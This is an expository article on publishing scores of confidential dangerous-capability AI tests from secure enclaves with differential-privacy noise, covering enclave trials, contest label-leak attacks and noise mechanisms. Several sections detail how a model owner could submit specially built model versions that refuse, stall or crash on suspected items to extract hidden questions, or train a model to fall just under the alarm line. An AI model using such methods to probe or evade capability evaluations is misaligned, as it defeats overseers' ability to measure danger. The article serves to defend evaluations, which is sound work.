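# Differentially private release of scores from small dangerous-capability tests

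## The confidential test and the promise of differential privacy

Differentially private score release is a method for publishing the result of a confidential AI test with a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about any single question. Here, the test is a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether an AI model can help with tasks such as weapons development or cyberattacks. Researchers in statistics and computer science developed differential privacy so that agencies could publish totals from census or medical records without exposing any one person's record. Score release applies the same protection to individual test questions.

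The test owner, which may be a state, a public institute or a company, has written a test and wants to keep its contents secret. The model owner, whose AI model takes the test, may be a rival and so may try to learn what is in it. The test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks, each worth between 0 and 1 point. The score is the number or share of items the model gets right. The model takes the test inside an enclave, a hardware-protected computer in which neither owner can see the other's secret. A submission is one run of one version of the model, and after each submission some result leaves the enclave.

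The score itself poses a difficulty because the enclave computes it from the items, so it carries some information about them. Encrypting the computation does not prevent this.

Our running example is a test with 40 items. The parties have agreed on an alarm line of 20, so a model with 20 or more correct answers counts as dangerous. The model being tested gets 24 right. The test owner wants the alarm to sound, but also wants the model owner to learn as little as possible about the questions.

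### Why the items are secret

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give two reasons for an evaluator to keep its questions private. The first is contamination. Once test questions get into a model's training data, a good score no longer shows that the model can handle questions it hasn't seen.

With a dangerous-capability test, the model owner is usually tempted to lower the score rather than raise it. Someone who knew five of the 24 items that the model gets right could train it to get those five wrong. The score would drop to 19, just under the alarm line, though the underlying ability would be more or less intact. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the American emissions test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. They suggest that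 the company could not have written such software without knowing the test procedure in detail.

Their second reason is that the questions themselves may be hazardous. A test on a subject that matters to national security can contain information that its owner would never want to publish, and a well-made question about weapons work may show a reader which step is the hard one. A leak of such a test does harm even if nobody trains on it.

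Ordinary testing exposes the test items to the model's owner. An outside evaluator normally reaches a proprietary model through an API, an interface that the owner runs on its own machines, and so has to send the owner every question in readable form. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, note that a person who sits a school exam remembers only a little of the questions afterwards, whereas each API call delivers the full text of an item to a party that can store it. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, cite a survey of published research which estimated that evaluators had exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, mostly unintentionally.

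Some companies promise not to keep what evaluators send. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check such a promise, and they point to the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles, who wrote a separate "semi-private" set for commercial APIs and held back their fully private set. The model owner could instead give the test owner the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that the test owner could run the test on its own computers. But weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs something that the other has good reason to withhold.

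### What the enclave trials protected

Enclaves offer a way out of that deadlock. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how they work in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in its working memory under a temporary key that even the data centre's operator cannot read, and it signs a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Both parties check the signed fingerprint against the software they have agreed on, and only then send in their secrets. The protection would still fail if the chip maker and the cloud provider colluded, or if the approved software contained a security flaw.

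In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the first trial across two organisations, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, for AISI's confidential data. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of both, each organisation read and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it. The whole procedure took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation. The rest was spent getting people's agreement.

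The trial's design hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from AISI. But *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, and the evaluating researcher could see the model's architecture. Only the researcher who had started the job received the result.

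Two years later, an evaluation in an enclave involved real secrets. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as the first of its kind on a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. A nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), conducted the evaluation. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second one with its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

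According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. The technical paper is slightly inconsistent about what the evaluator received. Its diagram of the method shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave, but in its account of the AILuminate run, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff graded them, so the evaluator saw individual answers as well as totals. In both versions, the results went to the evaluator. The paper gives no score and does not state the number of prompts.

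The protection had two gaps that partners on good terms could accept. Google could not rebuild the model's software from open components in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran beside their prompts. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, so the chain of trust included the model owner. A government testing a rival's model would probably not accept either gap.

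Even if engineers close those gaps, the enclave still has to release the score to someone. Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to explain what an enclave can do. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to the enclave, which announces who has more and then deletes everything. Neither sees the other's figure, but the announcement still reveals something about it. A millionaire with five million who hears that the other is richer learns that the other has more than five million. If they could repeat the comparison, and the first could enter any figure each time, a few dozen rounds would reveal the other's balance to the penny.

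*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) divides this problem into input privacy, which keeps secrets hidden during the computation, and output privacy, which limits what anyone can work out from the answer. An enclave provides input privacy, which was the focus of both trials. In each trial the result went to the evaluating side, so the model owner had no score from which to work anything out. A standing arrangement between rivals could hardly keep the result from the model owner, who must learn of an alarm to withdraw or repair the model and would presumably not accept a verdict that only the other side may see. The software in the 2026 pilot already lets the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the result.

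*Double Blind Evals* describes the release of aggregate metrics without mentioning noise or differential privacy, and no one appears to have announced an enclave test with noise in the six weeks after the pilot. The tools were available, since Beers and Toner list differential privacy among the techniques OpenMined's infrastructure uses, but nobody in the pilots had a pressing need for it.

Writers on AI evaluation who recommend differential privacy tend to want it to protect the model rather than the test. Tlaie and Farrell recommend it because an evaluator might use a series of performance reports to infer examples from the model's training data or details of its structure. Noise in the reports would make such inferences harder. The mathematics is the same in both uses, and only the protected records differ, being training examples in their case and test items in this one. A release can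 satisfy the guarantee for one set of records and give the other no protection, so readers told only that an evaluation "uses differential privacy" cannot know which records it protects.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Their idea also applies to tests if we change the terms.

Call two tests neighbouring if they have the same length and differ in exactly one item. If T is the 40-item test, then T′ might be the same test with question 17 taken out and some other question in its place. Let M be the procedure that runs the model on a test and releases a result, and let M involve some randomness, so that the same test can lead to different results on different occasions. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring tests T and T′ and every set S of possible results,

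Pr[M(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(T′) ∈ S].

The inequality means that replacing any one question with another leaves every possible output of the enclave almost as likely as before. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit: the two likelihoods can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more secrecy. The inequality also holds with T and T′ exchanged, because "every pair" includes both orders.

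Suppose that, with the real test inside, the enclave has a 4% chance of announcing "26". At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so if any single question is swapped, the chance of "26" must stay between about 3.6% and 4.4%. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and the chance can be anywhere from about 1.5% to 10.9%. At ε = 0 the chance cannot change at all, so the result has the same distribution for every test. This keeps the questions perfectly secret, but it makes the result useless, because an announcement that does not depend on the questions cannot depend on how the model answered them.

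Releasing an exact score fails the definition for every ε. Suppose the model answers question 17 correctly and its replacement wrongly. The true test then gives 24 with certainty, and the neighbouring test gives 23. The result "24" has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no finite multiple of 0 reaches 1. Releasing only the verdict "at or above 20" also fails, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring tests, including a pair on which the model scores 20 and 19. This is true even though swapping one question cannot change the verdict when the actual score is 24.

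So the enclave has to randomise what it releases, usually by adding noise to the score (a later section covers the shape of the noise). Truong and colleagues discuss a different reason for randomness in their review of economic models of people who adapt to a known scoring rule. One result, by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, is that the rule needs some randomness to achieve the best overall outcome when that outcome includes what participants spend on gaming it. This argument concerns incentives, and a hidden test that draws fresh questions for every run would satisfy it. It does not quantify how much anyone learns about an item, as differential privacy does.

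Three features of the definition matter when the model owner is a rival. The bound holds whatever the owner already knows, even if they know the other 39 questions word for word. It also holds whatever the owner does with the released result, because further computation can't extract more information about the test than the result contains. Finally, it must hold for any model the owner submits, including one built only to find out about question 17.

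Many practical schemes use a slightly weaker guarantee with a second number, δ (delta):

Pr[M(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(T′) ∈ S] + δ.

The δ is a small allowance by which the ε bound may fail. It permits more convenient noise and better accounting when there are many releases, but a sensible value lies orders of magnitude below one divided by the number of items. For example, a procedure could ignore the model and print one of the 40 questions at random. Swapping one question changes the outcome only if that question is drawn, which happens one time in 40. The procedure therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/40 = 0.025, yet it reveals a secret question on every run. A δ of 0.025 is far too large for this test, though it may look strict to someone used to statistical significance levels.

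### From epsilon to beliefs

A factor between likelihoods is hard to negotiate over, but it is easier to judge when expressed as a change in what the model owner believes.

Suppose the model owner suspects that the 17th place in the test holds question A, and thinks that it otherwise holds a given alternative, question B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after seeing a result equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the result's likelihood under A to its likelihood under B. The two hypotheses describe neighbouring tests, so with δ = 0 this ratio is at most e^ε. Someone who starts at even odds can therefore end at odds of no more than e^ε to 1, which is a probability of

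e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For a different starting belief p, the ceiling is p·e^ε / (p·e^ε + 1 − p), whether A has one alternative or many. The formula applies even if the model owner doesn't know the other 39 questions, as long as the choice between A and its alternatives doesn't affect what the model owner expects those 39 to be. This condition fails when the test owner has written questions in closely related families, and the ceilings for a single question are then too low.

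| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 69.1% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 60.0% |

If a model owner has narrowed the matter down to two equally likely candidates, a release at ε = 0.1 could raise their confidence in one of them from 50% to at most about 52%. At ε = 1 the limit is about 73%, which is still too uncertain to base a training programme on. At ε = 3 it is about 95%, the level of confidence scientists usually ask for, and at ε = 5 it is about 99%, so little protection remains.

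The other columns show lower probabilities, and they may be more realistic for many tests. A model owner with a hundred equally plausible candidates for the 17th place starts by giving each a 1% probability, and even ε = 3 can't raise any of them above about 17%. The secrecy a given ε provides therefore depends on how well the model owner can guess the questions beforehand. The test owner will seldom know this, which is one reason ε is hard to choose by calculation alone.

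Beliefs can also fall, but one that starts at even odds can fall no lower than 1/(1 + e^ε), or 26.9% at ε = 1. A model owner also makes progress by ruling out candidates.

All of these figures are worst-case limits. If the model answers both A and B correctly, the score is the same whichever of them is in the test, so nobody can work out which it was from the noisy score. That is possible only if the model does better on one than on the other. The model owner chooses which model to submit, however, and could choose one that does.

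## How exact scores give away test items

Suppose the model owner suspects that a certain question is in the test. They submit their model, which answers that question correctly, and the enclave announces a score of 24. Then they submit a second version, identical except that it answers the question incorrectly. The score drops to 23 if the question is in the test and stays at 24 if it isn't.

Language models often vary their answers from run to run, which could shift a score by a point or two and hide the difference. But the model owner decides what to submit and can switch this variation off.

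The owner can also use the second version to check many suspected questions at once. If it answers 500 of them wrongly, the score falls by the number that are in the test. If exactly one question on a list of 1,000 is in the test, the owner can find it by halving the list with each submission, which takes ten submissions plus the first one for comparison. This method finds only questions that the model normally gets right. For the other 16 items, the owner has to teach the second version an answer to the suspected question and see whether the score rises.

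### How much one score can carry

The number of possible scores limits how much an exact score can reveal. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A 40-item test marked right or wrong has 41 possible scores, so an exact score carries at most log₂(41), or about 5.4 bits. It carries that much only if the model owner thought all 41 scores were equally likely beforehand. An owner who thought the model had an independent 60% chance of getting each item right learns about 3.7 bits. Partial credit raises the limit because it allows more possible scores.

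This ceiling implies a minimum number of submissions needed to be sure of revealing a whole test. Suppose the model owner has a list of 1,000 questions and knows it contains all 40 test items. There are about 2²³⁸ ways to choose 40 questions from 1,000, so no strategy can be sure of identifying the test with fewer than 45 exact scores.

However, the ceiling on total bits does little to protect any single item. Whether a suspected question is in the test is at most one bit of information, and two exact scores are enough to determine it with certainty. A test owner who stays under the ceiling can still reveal the item the model owner cares about most. Differential privacy instead limits what a release reveals about each item separately.

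### Attacks on machine-learning contests

Most public evidence that scores leak information comes from machine-learning contests on sites such as Kaggle. Contestants typically receive examples without the correct answers, called labels. They submit predictions, and the site returns a score.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an attack on a contest on cervical cancer screening. The test had 512 images, each in one of three categories, and contestants could submit up to five times a day. For each image, they gave a probability for every category. The site returned the log-loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the contestant gave the true category. A perfect entry scores 0, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply.

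Whitehill worked through the images in small batches, usually of six. Six images with three possible categories each have 729 combinations of labels, and he chose probabilities so that each combination would produce a noticeably different score. He gave all the images he had not yet reached a probability of one third per category, so they added a known amount to the score. A computer could then find the combination that matched the score. Without ever training a model on the scans, he recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions and reached a loss of 0.00000, which put him fourth out of 848 contestants.

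The organisers based the final ranking on a larger set of images, three quarters of which the site had never scored for contestants, and Whitehill dropped to 225th. This protected the prize money, but he still had the 512 labels. The owner of a dangerous-capability test can't rely on the same defence, because an item is no longer secret once the model owner identifies it, whatever the final score.

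A single score can reveal the correct labels when the test is very small. In *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015), the score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Whitehill gives predictions for four examples where an AUC of 0.75 fits only one set of labels. In a second case, with 45 negative and 55 positive examples, a contestant who knows those totals and scores 0.985 can be certain of 24 of the 100 labels. He also proves that, for any given AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of labelings that fit it can grow exponentially with the size of the test. Trying every possibility is therefore practical only on small tests, such as one with 40 items.

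With log-loss, a single submission can in theory reveal every label in even a large test. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) assign a different prime number to each example and build the predictions from those primes. The contestant can then convert the score into the product of the primes that belong to the positive examples. With five examples and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a product of 165 can only be 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth examples are positive. The method needs a score with enough digits to determine the product. At ordinary computer precision, an attack on a large test has to be spread over several submissions.

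Blum and Hardt devised a cruder attack that needs only the share of correct answers. The contestant submits a list of random guesses at yes-or-no labels. By chance, the share correct is usually a little above or below 50%. If it is below, the contestant reverses every guess, so each list ends up slightly better than chance. A majority vote over many such lists is much more accurate than any one of them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran this attack on 1,000 examples, and the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within about 1,000 submissions.

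The number of submissions needed grows in proportion to the number of labels, so about 45 submissions would be enough to reach 80% on a list of 40.

Publishing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng describes a contestant with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches which account ranks higher. Each change of order shows whether the new answer was right, and the contestant can eventually learn all the answers. An enclave that announced only whether a new version did better than the last would be open to a similar attack.

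### What changes when the questions are hidden

In most of these attacks, the contestant already has the questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "challenge" setup, where developers see the test data but not the labels, from a "private" setup, where they see neither. The enclave test is private in this sense. Its questions are the main secret, and a model owner who guesses one may already know the right answer.

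The attack is harder against a test run in an enclave, because the model's owner can't single out an unseen item by its number, whereas a Kaggle contestant can change the prediction for image 317 only. The owner has to build the model to react to what a question contains, and the simplest way is to work from a list of suspected questions. An owner with no good guesses about the questions learns much less from each score than Whitehill did.

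But the model reads the questions, and the owner can make its answers depend on any feature of the text. For example, a version could refuse every question that mentions a certain virus. Its score would drop by the number of those questions that the model normally gets right, which starts to reveal the test's topics. By using narrower features, the owner could in principle reconstruct an unknown question piece by piece, though slowly. Each letter of English text carries roughly one bit of information even for a reader who is good at guessing what comes next, so a 300-letter question would take at least 56 exact scores at 5.4 bits each.

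A test owner would have trouble spotting such a version because the enclave hides the model. Even inspecting the model might not help. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), a second paper by the same researchers, describes a small addition to an ordinary neural network that carries out their attack while the network still looks harmless. The paper also notes that some contests hide both questions and labels and ask for a model rather than a list of predictions, as an enclave test does.

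Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, considered almost the same arrangement, in which a buyer wants to test a seller's AI model on a secret test and a cryptographic protocol replaces the enclave. They point out that a seller can still learn about the test by collecting pairs of models and scores, and that several sellers can pool their pairs. They propose a randomised reusable-test algorithm as a remedy.

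Pooling makes a limit on submissions harder to enforce. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of a dental-scan contest that counted only each team's latest entry. The organisers found accounts with identical scores on many test cases and concluded that one group had probably used several accounts. Companies in the same country could do something similar under different names, perhaps with their government's help.

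### Why rounding and small errors are not enough

A test owner might try to prevent this by rounding the score or adding a small error to it. Whether that helps depends first on how the test measures performance.

Log-loss has no upper limit, so one example can outweigh all the others. Contest sites usually don't allow predictions of exactly zero, but the floor can be as low as 10⁻¹⁵. At that floor, a confident mistake on one image adds about 34.5 to the total before averaging, whereas an even guess among three categories adds 1.1. In their second paper, Aggarwal and colleagues use this to recover labels from noisy scores. If every reported score is within a known error τ of the true score, the contestant can still identify the correct labels as long as any two sets of labels would produce true scores at least 2τ apart. The contestant creates these gaps by choosing predictions that weight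 the examples in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives every combination of labels a different total. If the organiser adds more noise, the contestant can scale up all the weights. With unlimited precision and computing time, the contestant can recover every label from a single noisy score.

A capability test could have the same problem if it reported the average time a model took to finish its tasks. A model built to stall for a week on one suspected task would raise the average over 40 tasks by about four hours if that task were in the test. Rounding to the nearest minute, or adding a few random minutes, would not hide the increase.

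In the running example, no item can add more than one point, so nobody can use this trick, but rounding still fails to protect the test items. If the enclave rounds to the nearest five, a true score of 23 becomes 25 and 22 becomes 20. A model owner can make the model refuse a growing share of questions until the announced score is about to change. One suspected question then decides whether the enclave announces 25 or 20. The same happens at the alarm line if the enclave announces only whether the model reached 20. The model owner needs extra submissions to reach one of these thresholds, but the answer there is as certain as it was with exact scores.

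Adding small random errors to the scores has a similar weakness. Suppose the enclave adds −1, 0 or +1 to each score with equal probability, and the model owner submits the version that gets the suspected question wrong. If the question is in the test, the true score is 23 and the announced score will be 22, 23 or 24. Otherwise the true score is 24 and the announced score will be 23, 24 or 25. An announced score of 22 therefore shows that the question is in the test, and 25 shows that it isn't. The owner has a one-in-three chance of getting such a conclusive score, and can submit again after a 23 or 24.

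Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a much more general result in 2003. In their setup, a database holds a secret 0 or 1 for each of n people. A user may pick any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and the answer may be off by some error. If the error is well below √n, the user can recover almost the whole database from about n(log n)² questions about random groups, with a manageable amount of computing. This works no matter how the database's owner chooses errors within that limit.

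The reason is easiest to see when the user asks about every possible group and no answer is off by more than E. The user looks for any list of 0s and 1s, one for each person, whose counts are all within E of the answers. Some people may have a true value of 1 but a 0 on this list. In the group of exactly those people, the true count is the size of the group and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a true value of 0 but a 1 on the list, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 40 people and errors of at most 1, the user gets at least 36 right.

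Suppose the model owner has narrowed each of the test's 40 places down to two candidate questions, A and B. They can submit a version of the model that correctly answers only the A candidates for a chosen group of places. Its score is the number of places in the group that hold A, the kind of count Dinur and Nissim studied. Even if the enclave adds −1, 0 or +1 to each score, a standard least-squares fit to about 100 random groups would usually get at least 39 of the 40 places right, whereas asking about every group would take about a trillion submissions.

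For 40 items, √n is about 6. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so 6 is only a rough guide for a test this small. An error of up to 6 could turn a true score of 24 into anything from 18 to 30, and the alarm might not sound. A test owner can't answer unlimited submissions accurately and also keep the items secret, so they have to limit submissions or accept larger errors. Differential privacy can be used to calculate how much of each is needed. It sets the amount of noise according to the most that one item can change the score. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend such noise as the rigorous defence against their own attacks.

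### The ARC Prize's private set

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles mentioned earlier, had a small hidden test that many people used repeatedly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Between 2020 and 2024, the organisers of four competitions ran contestants' entries on the same 100 private tasks and reported the scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that the organisers reported about 10,000 scores in total. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the competition, gave a figure of the same order of magnitude in a post about its 2024 contest, but it counted attempted submissions rather than reported scores.

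A score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values, so 10,000 scores could carry up to about 67,000 bits. The real amount must have been far lower, because contestants often submitted variations on the same program and could roughly predict the result. Chollet and colleagues think participants could still infer features of the hidden tasks, deliberately or not, from how their scores changed as they revised their programs. They call this a substantial risk but don't document a case of it.

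Rising scores can't settle the question, because a model can get better at a hidden test without learning anything from its scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version of the puzzles, argues that developers can train a model on so many similar tasks that they effectively cover every kind the test might contain. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour numbering, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI.

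The organisers have since split their hidden tasks into two sets. The second version has 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the contest and another 120 private tasks for the final result, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 contest alone drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, more than the old set had received in total, but the running scores no longer came from the tasks that decided the winner. The third version, which consists of small games, is split in a similar way. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays them, lists 55 semi-private and 55 private games. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which describes an entry to the current contest, gives a total of 110 hidden games and reports that the public leaderboard uses half of them.

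ARC Prize also has a written policy for testing commercial models. Companies must agree not to retain the tasks, and they should not expect to use the evaluations for repeated feedback during development. The foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to check for overfitting, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year. The policy includes no added noise on the scores and no numerical limit on what a company may learn from them.

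Replacing the test is an effective way to stop scores from accumulating, and schools have long done it. Buchsbaum and colleagues report that the organisation behind the American SAT exam tested 1.8 million prospective students in 2017 with only seven versions, each used on a single date. However, every additional date requires writing a new test from scratch.

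## Adding noise to one score, and who draws the noise

Test owners who can't write a new test for every submission can add noise to the scores instead. Adding −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability failed because it changed the score by at most 1, so an announced score of 22 ruled out a true score of 24. Noise that satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 can't have such a limit, because any announced score that is possible under one test must also be possible under its neighbours.

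### The recipe for a count

The amount of noise depends on the score's sensitivity, which is the most the score can change when one item is replaced. On a 40-question test, replacing one question changes the number of correct answers by at most 1, because the model's marks on the other 39 stay the same. The number of correct answers therefore has a sensitivity of 1. The share of correct answers has a sensitivity of 1/40, but the noise shrinks in the same proportion, so it makes no difference which of the two the enclave reports.

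The standard method adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Its density, (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|), has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The average size of the noise equals the scale, so the average error is one point at ε = 1 and ten points at ε = 0.1.

Laplace noise turns a score of 24 into something like 23.2817. For a test marked right or wrong, the enclave can use a whole-number version called the geometric mechanism, or discrete Laplace noise. It adds a whole number Z with

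P(Z = z) = (1 − a)/(1 + a) × a^|z|, where a = e^−ε.

Each step away from zero multiplies the probability by a, and the fraction in front makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof that this satisfies the definition is short. Let s and s′ be the model's true scores on two neighbouring tests, and let r be any whole number the enclave might announce. It announces r when the draw is r − s in one case and r − s′ in the other, so

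P(r given s) / P(r given s′) = a^(|r − s| − |r − s′|).

Since s and s′ differ by at most 1, their distances from r also differ by at most 1. The exponent therefore lies between −1 and 1, and the ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. Adding up probabilities preserves this bound, so it holds for any set of results. The same argument works for Laplace noise. If the sensitivity were a larger number Δ, the distances could differ by up to Δ, and the noise would need a scale of Δ/ε.

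Suppose one score is released at ε = 1. The model owner suspects that a certain question is in the test and has worked out that the true score is 24 if the question is included and 23 if it isn't. Before the release, they consider the two cases equally likely.

| Announced score | Chance if the question is in the test | Chance if it isn't | Belief afterwards that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or lower | 9.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
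| 23 | 17.0% | 46.2% | 26.9% |
| 24 | 46.2% | 17.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 17.0% | 6.3% | 73.1% |
| 26 or higher | 9.9% | 3.6% | 73.1% |

The model owner ends at 73.1% or 26.9%, the limits for ε = 1 given earlier. An announced 30 is no stronger evidence than an announced 24, so a lucky draw can't settle the matter for the owner.

The announced score can fall outside the range of the test. At ε = 0.1, a true score of 24 is announced as more than 40 about 10% of the time and as less than 0 about 4% of the time. The enclave can replace scores above 40 with 40 and scores below 0 with 0 without weakening the guarantee.

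### Why the geometric shape suits a count

Many other kinds of noise would satisfy the definition, but none is more useful for a count than geometric noise. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, consider someone who has prior beliefs about the true count and assume only that the person's loss never decreases as the error grows. They prove that no ε-differentially private mechanism gives this person a lower expected loss than the geometric mechanism, provided that the person reinterprets the announced number in light of those beliefs.

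Suppose a regulator is sure that the model's true score is either 15 or 24, and thinks the two equally likely. At ε = 1, the announced score equals the true score only 46% of the time. But if the regulator reads any announced score of 20 or more as 24, and anything lower as 15, they will be right 99.5% of the time.

People can do this reinterpreting themselves, so the enclave can send both owners the same figure. Sending each owner a separate figure would release the score twice and weaken the privacy guarantee.

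*Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010) extends the result to people who want to limit their worst-case loss rather than their expected loss. Both results concern a single count. A score with partial credit is a sum of fractions, which neither result covers. *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* (2010) shows that guarantees this strong are impossible for some kinds of query.

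Gaussian (bell-curve) noise is a common alternative, but it can't satisfy the definition with δ = 0. If σ is its standard deviation, an announced score r is e^((2r − 47)/(2σ²)) times as likely when the true score is 24 as when it is 23. At σ = 4, this factor is 1.03 for an announced score of 24, but it reaches e at 39.5 and keeps growing, so no fixed ε bounds it for every announced score. When the true score is 24, the announced score exceeds 39.5 about once in 19,000 releases. δ allows for these rare cases, so the noise satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00006.

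Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single score, since geometric noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 1.4 and needs no δ. Gaussian noise does better over many releases. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) compares geometric noise with whole-number Gaussian noise at a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million. Geometric noise has the lower variance for up to about ten counts, but for 100 counts its variance is 69% higher.

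### What keeps the sensitivity at 1

Noise with an average size of one point can be too small if the model remembers earlier questions, because replacing one question can then change the score by many points. Suppose the model owner builds a version that answers normally until it is given the suspected question, then refuses that question and every later one. If the suspected question comes first in the test, the score is 0, and if another question takes its place, the score is about 24. To protect against such models, the test owner would have to assume a sensitivity of 40, and at ε = 1 the noise would then average 40 points on a 40-question test.

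The enclave must therefore restore the model to the same saved state before every question and erase the conversation, the caches and any files the model has written. If a task gives the model a simulated computer to break into, the next task needs a fresh copy of that computer. If another AI model grades the answers, it must also be reset before each one, and it can't grade on a curve, because one answer would then affect the marks of the rest.

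Private data systems face the same problem. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) describes software for sharing research data, which uses a special-purpose programming language as one protection against "state attacks". The model owner supplies the model, so a test owner can't restrict it in this way, and the enclave has to do the erasing.

Items can also affect one another when a processor handles several at once, which is called batching, because small rounding differences can make the answer to one question depend on which others are in its batch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that the AI company DeepSeek has released code that removes this dependence. With only 40 items, an enclave could instead run them one at a time.

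Partial credit does not raise the sensitivity above 1 as long as every mark stays between 0 and 1. The scoring software should enforce these limits, because a faulty grader might otherwise award 100 points for one answer. To use geometric noise, the enclave first has to round the total to a whole number. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so totals of 22.5 and 23.5 become 22 and 24, which raises the sensitivity to 2. Always rounding halves up keeps it at 1.

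Crashes and time-outs must count as wrong answers. If a crash ended the whole test, the model owner could submit a version that crashes on the suspected question and see whether any result came out.

Leaving failed items out of the total doesn't work either. Suppose a version crashes on every question except A, which it answers correctly, and B, which it answers wrongly. It scores 100% (one out of one) on a test that contains A but not B, and 0% on the neighbouring test that replaces A with B.

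Every item also needs its own time limit, because under a shared limit one slow item could use up the time for the rest. The enclave should release the result at a time fixed in advance. Otherwise a model could stall on the suspected question and delay the announcement, and its owner would learn from the delay that the question was on the test.

### Why a model's own randomness is not enough

A model's answers already vary from run to run, so one might object that the enclave doesn't need to add noise. If a model has an independent 60% chance of getting each of 40 items right, its score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, more than twice that of geometric noise at ε = 1.

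But the model owner can switch this variation off. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model's output is already repeatable to the last bit on many fast systems if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same.

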